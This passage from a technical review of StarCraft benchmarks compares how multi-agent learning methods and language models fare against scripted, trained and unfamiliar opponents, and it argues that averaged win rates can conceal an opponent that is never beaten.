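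In paired mode, Li and colleagues had every algorithm play with five Marines against six controlled by COMA, the weakest algorithm on the equal maps. Nearly all of them lost almost every battle. This result resembles the zero in StarCraft II, but COMA's advantage was the extra Marine, and *StarCraft+* describes it as impossible for nine Marines to beat ten. Losing to a larger army does not show that strategies beat each other in a cycle. The two players in a full StarCraft II game start with equal resources, so an unbeaten opponent there must owe its record to how it plays.

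Mixed mode is fairer in this respect on the equal maps, and its opponents are more varied than SMAC's. However, teams train and test against the same nine opponents, and the score combines the results against all of them. If the nine appear equally often, a team that always lost to one and beat the rest would still win 89% of its battles. DOP averaged 80%, so there could be an opponent it never beats.

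A further experiment did match one team against another. Teams trained in either SC2BA mode played teams that had trained only against the built-in AI, and won more often than their opponents. Paired training did slightly better than mixed training. This is encouraging because the paired teams had probably not met these opponents before, whereas the mixed teams may have trained against some of them. The experiment produced a result for every pairing, which a win-rate matrix needs, but the main comparison averages those results.

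### Tactics held back for the test

*SMAC-Hard* (Deng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) showed that teams learn to exploit a flaw in SMAC's single enemy script. The enemy's units sometimes get stuck when they reach the team's starting point, so a team can hide at first and then kill them one at a time. SMAC-HARD gives the enemy several scripts, written with the help of language models, and chooses one at random for each battle.

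Learning can become much harder when the enemy chooses between even two slightly different tactics. Deng and colleagues trained QMIX and MAPPO to control 10 Marines against 11. Both won all or nearly all their battles within 2 million steps when the enemy always fired at the nearest unit or always fired at the weakest. When the enemy chose between these tactics at random, QMIX won 37% of its battles and MAPPO won 39%.

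The two tactics call for opposite responses. If the enemy fires at the nearest unit, a damaged Marine should step back. If it fires at the weakest, the damaged Marine should move forward and draw its fire while the others attack. The team therefore has to work out which enemy it faces. In this simple case, lessons from different opponents conflict. More training seems to help, as QMIX won 68% of games after 10 million steps on the same map with the benchmark's own mixture of scripts.

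In the "black-box" test, Deng and colleagues trained four algorithms for 10 million steps against SMAC's usual enemy and then tested them against the mixed scripts. The table compares their results on five maps with those of the same algorithms after 10 million steps of training on the scripts themselves. Each figure is the best win rate among the four:

| Battle | Trained on SMAC's usual enemy | Trained on the mixed scripts |
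|---|---|---|
| **Mixed Terran force (MMM)** | 0% | 99% |
| **25 Marines against 25** | 0% | 78% |
| **Ten Marines against 11** | 0% | 68% |
| **Two Marines against one Zealot** | 0% | 0% |
| **Three Stalkers against five Zealots** | 86% | 94% |

All four algorithms had an average win rate of zero on 12 of the 23 maps, so their teams beat none of the scripts there. If the four teams on such a map were a population, their RPP would be zero, as it was for the five StarCraft II populations of Garnelo and colleagues.

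Most of these scripts were beatable, since on ten of the 12 maps at least one of the four algorithms won more than a quarter of its battles when it trained on them. So most of the zeros seem to come from a mismatch between training and testing, which is also the most likely cause of the zero in StarCraft II. SMAC-HARD supports that explanation for StarCraft II only by analogy, because its teams had trained against a single simple enemy and fought battles with no economy.

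Training on a harder task sometimes helped against unfamiliar scripts. For three of the four algorithms, three Stalkers did better after learning to fight five Zealots than after learning to fight three. QPLEX improved the most, from 36% to 86%. Deng and colleagues suggest that Stalkers can beat three Zealots just by attacking, but have to keep shooting and retreating to beat five, and that this skill also works against other enemies. The fourth algorithm, HAPPO, fell from 37% to zero.

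Rafieioskouei, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *SLICR*, extended SMAC-HARD with opponents trained by three algorithms. In one of their settings, none of the test opponents' strategies appear in training. They compared two methods that try to infer the opponent's strategy from what a team can see: LIAM, an existing method, and their own, SLICR. These were the approximate win rates with three Stalkers against three Zealots:

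| Method | Opponents seen in training | Unseen opponents |
|---|---|---|
| **LIAM** | 40% | Rarely won |
| **SLICR** | 100% | 90% |

LIAM did moderately well against familiar opponents but almost always lost to new ones. SLICR's success is harder to interpret because the method both tries to identify the opponent and rewards agents according to a logical description of their goal. A version without opponent identification did just as well on this map, with a median of 87% against unseen opponents compared with 86% for the full method. The reward may therefore have mattered more here than recognising the opponent. The opponents may also have been fairly alike, since teams trained for the same battle by different algorithms can end up with similar tactics.

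### Language models in the full game

Large language models can play StarCraft II without training against its opponents, but researchers have tested them mostly against the built-in AI. One obstacle is speed, because the game continues while a model computes its next action. *Orak* (2025) avoids this by pausing the game for each decision.

In *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025), a small language model won 73% of its games against the strongest built-in opponent that does not cheat. Both players used the same race in every game. The model's extra training used games that its own system had won.

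*JEV-Star* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the game running while its models compute. GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest models, sets longer-term goals, such as saving for a second base. A faster model called JEV chooses each action, typically in less than half a second. Neither model was trained specifically for StarCraft II in this project. The system won all four of its games against opponents that do not cheat, including two at the highest non-cheating level. It lost its only game against an opponent that sees more of the map than a player normally can. It always played Protoss against Zerg, on one map.

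In SMAC-HARD, the same system played three battles on each of 35 maps. It won only seven of the 105 battles and had no wins on 29 maps. Three attempts are too few to show that it can't win on a particular map, but its overall record is clearly poor. A player with a good economy can beat the built-in opponent despite controlling its units badly, but a stronger opponent could probably exploit that weakness.

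Testing such a system against many opponents would be expensive. A full game cost an average of $3.71 in model fees. At that price, the 2,720 games needed to test one AlphaStar agent against all 17 validation agents would cost about $10,000.

### Two contests in Brood War

Two 2026 contests between language models use StarCraft: Brood War, the expansion to the original 1998 game, instead of StarCraft II. Models write programs that play the game in StarSkirmish and play it live themselves in Brood War Bench.

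The October version, which McPheeters (2026) describes in *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, has each model write five Protoss bots, with one hour for each. The bots then play 13 fixed opponents: ten competitive bots written by people and three simple demonstration bots. A model's score is the average win rate of its five bots.

GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, but it won only 7% of its games (about 19 of 270) against the three strongest opponents, Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain. Even if all 19 wins came against one opponent, it would have beaten that opponent in only 21% of their games. The main score is a poor measure of performance against these three, because a bot that lost every game to them could still score 77 out of 100 by beating the other ten.

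The September version, described in *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026), fitted Elo ratings to games among 62 bots, 50 of them written by language models, so a model's rating depended partly on which other models took part. With a fixed set of opponents, the organiser can score a new model without replaying everyone else's games, and scores from different months are easier to compare.

In September, a model's score was based on the results its Elo rating predicted against 12 reference bots. The Elo formula never predicts a win rate of exactly zero, so the score could not show that a bot had lost every game to one opponent. The October score uses actual win rates, though it still averages them.

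During the hour, a model can practise against bots in five tiers. The tiers contain 13 bots in total, so models can apparently practise against every opponent in the test set. According to McPheeters, the strongest predictor of a model's score was how much it practised against the seven strongest bots. This fits the idea that agents need difficult opponents in training, but there were only nine models, and the better ones may simply have chosen better practice. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 37, close to third place, after practising almost entirely against weaker bots.

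In *Brood War Bench*, language models play against each other. The contest had 171 matches, exactly enough for 19 systems to play each other once. OpenAI's Astra model won all 18 of its games at its highest tested thinking setting, but the benchmark's creator, Swerdlow, judged that none of the models played above beginner level. Sending a single worker to harass the enemy base worked well because the defending model often spent dozens of seconds thinking about it and did nothing else.

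Swerdlow believes that a human beginner using a "photon rush", or cannon rush, would have won every one of these games. The contest did not test this. If Swerdlow is right, Astra would lose every game to a simple strategy despite its 100% win rate.

### Which designs could reveal an unbeaten opponent?

| Benchmark | Test opponents | New to the agents? | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SMAC and SMACv2** | One scripted enemy | No | Win rate |
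| **Two-Bridge** | One scripted enemy | No | Win rate |
| **SC2BA, mixed mode** | Nine frozen teams | No | Average win rate |
| **SMAC-HARD, black-box test** | Several scripts | Yes | Average win rate on each map |
| **SLICR's version of SMAC-HARD** | Trained teams and built-in AI | Yes, in one setting | Win rate on each map |
| **StarSkirmish v0.2** | 13 bots | No, open for practice | Average win rate |
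| **Brood War Bench** | Other language models | Unclear | Average win rate |

A benchmark with one opponent can show that a task is too hard for current methods, but it cannot show that a method does well on average and still has almost no chance against one particular opponent. The language models' games against the built-in AI have the same limitation. Brood War Bench has more varied players, but it leaves out the cannon rusher that Swerdlow expects to beat all of them.

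SC2BA's mixed mode and StarSkirmish average results across opponents, so their scores could hide an opponent that is never beaten. StarSkirmish would be easy to score differently, because each bot plays every opponent 18 times. A model's five bots could be treated as a population, and a table of their results against each opponent would show whether any opponent won all 90 games. If one did, the five bots' average win rate against it would be at most about 3%, with 95% confidence.

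SMAC-HARD's black-box test has already revealed such opponents, but only because some of its averages were exactly zero. On the other 11 maps, a team with a positive average may still have lost every battle to one of the scripts. SLICR's version also pools results across its unseen opponents, so it could hide the same kind of failure.

Both tests are also limited to short fights. None of these benchmarks tests the full StarCraft II game against a varied set of unfamiliar opponents and reports the result for each one. AlphaStar's 2019 evaluation against 17 validation agents came closer, but Vinyals and colleagues reported only how many of the 17 the main agents beat.
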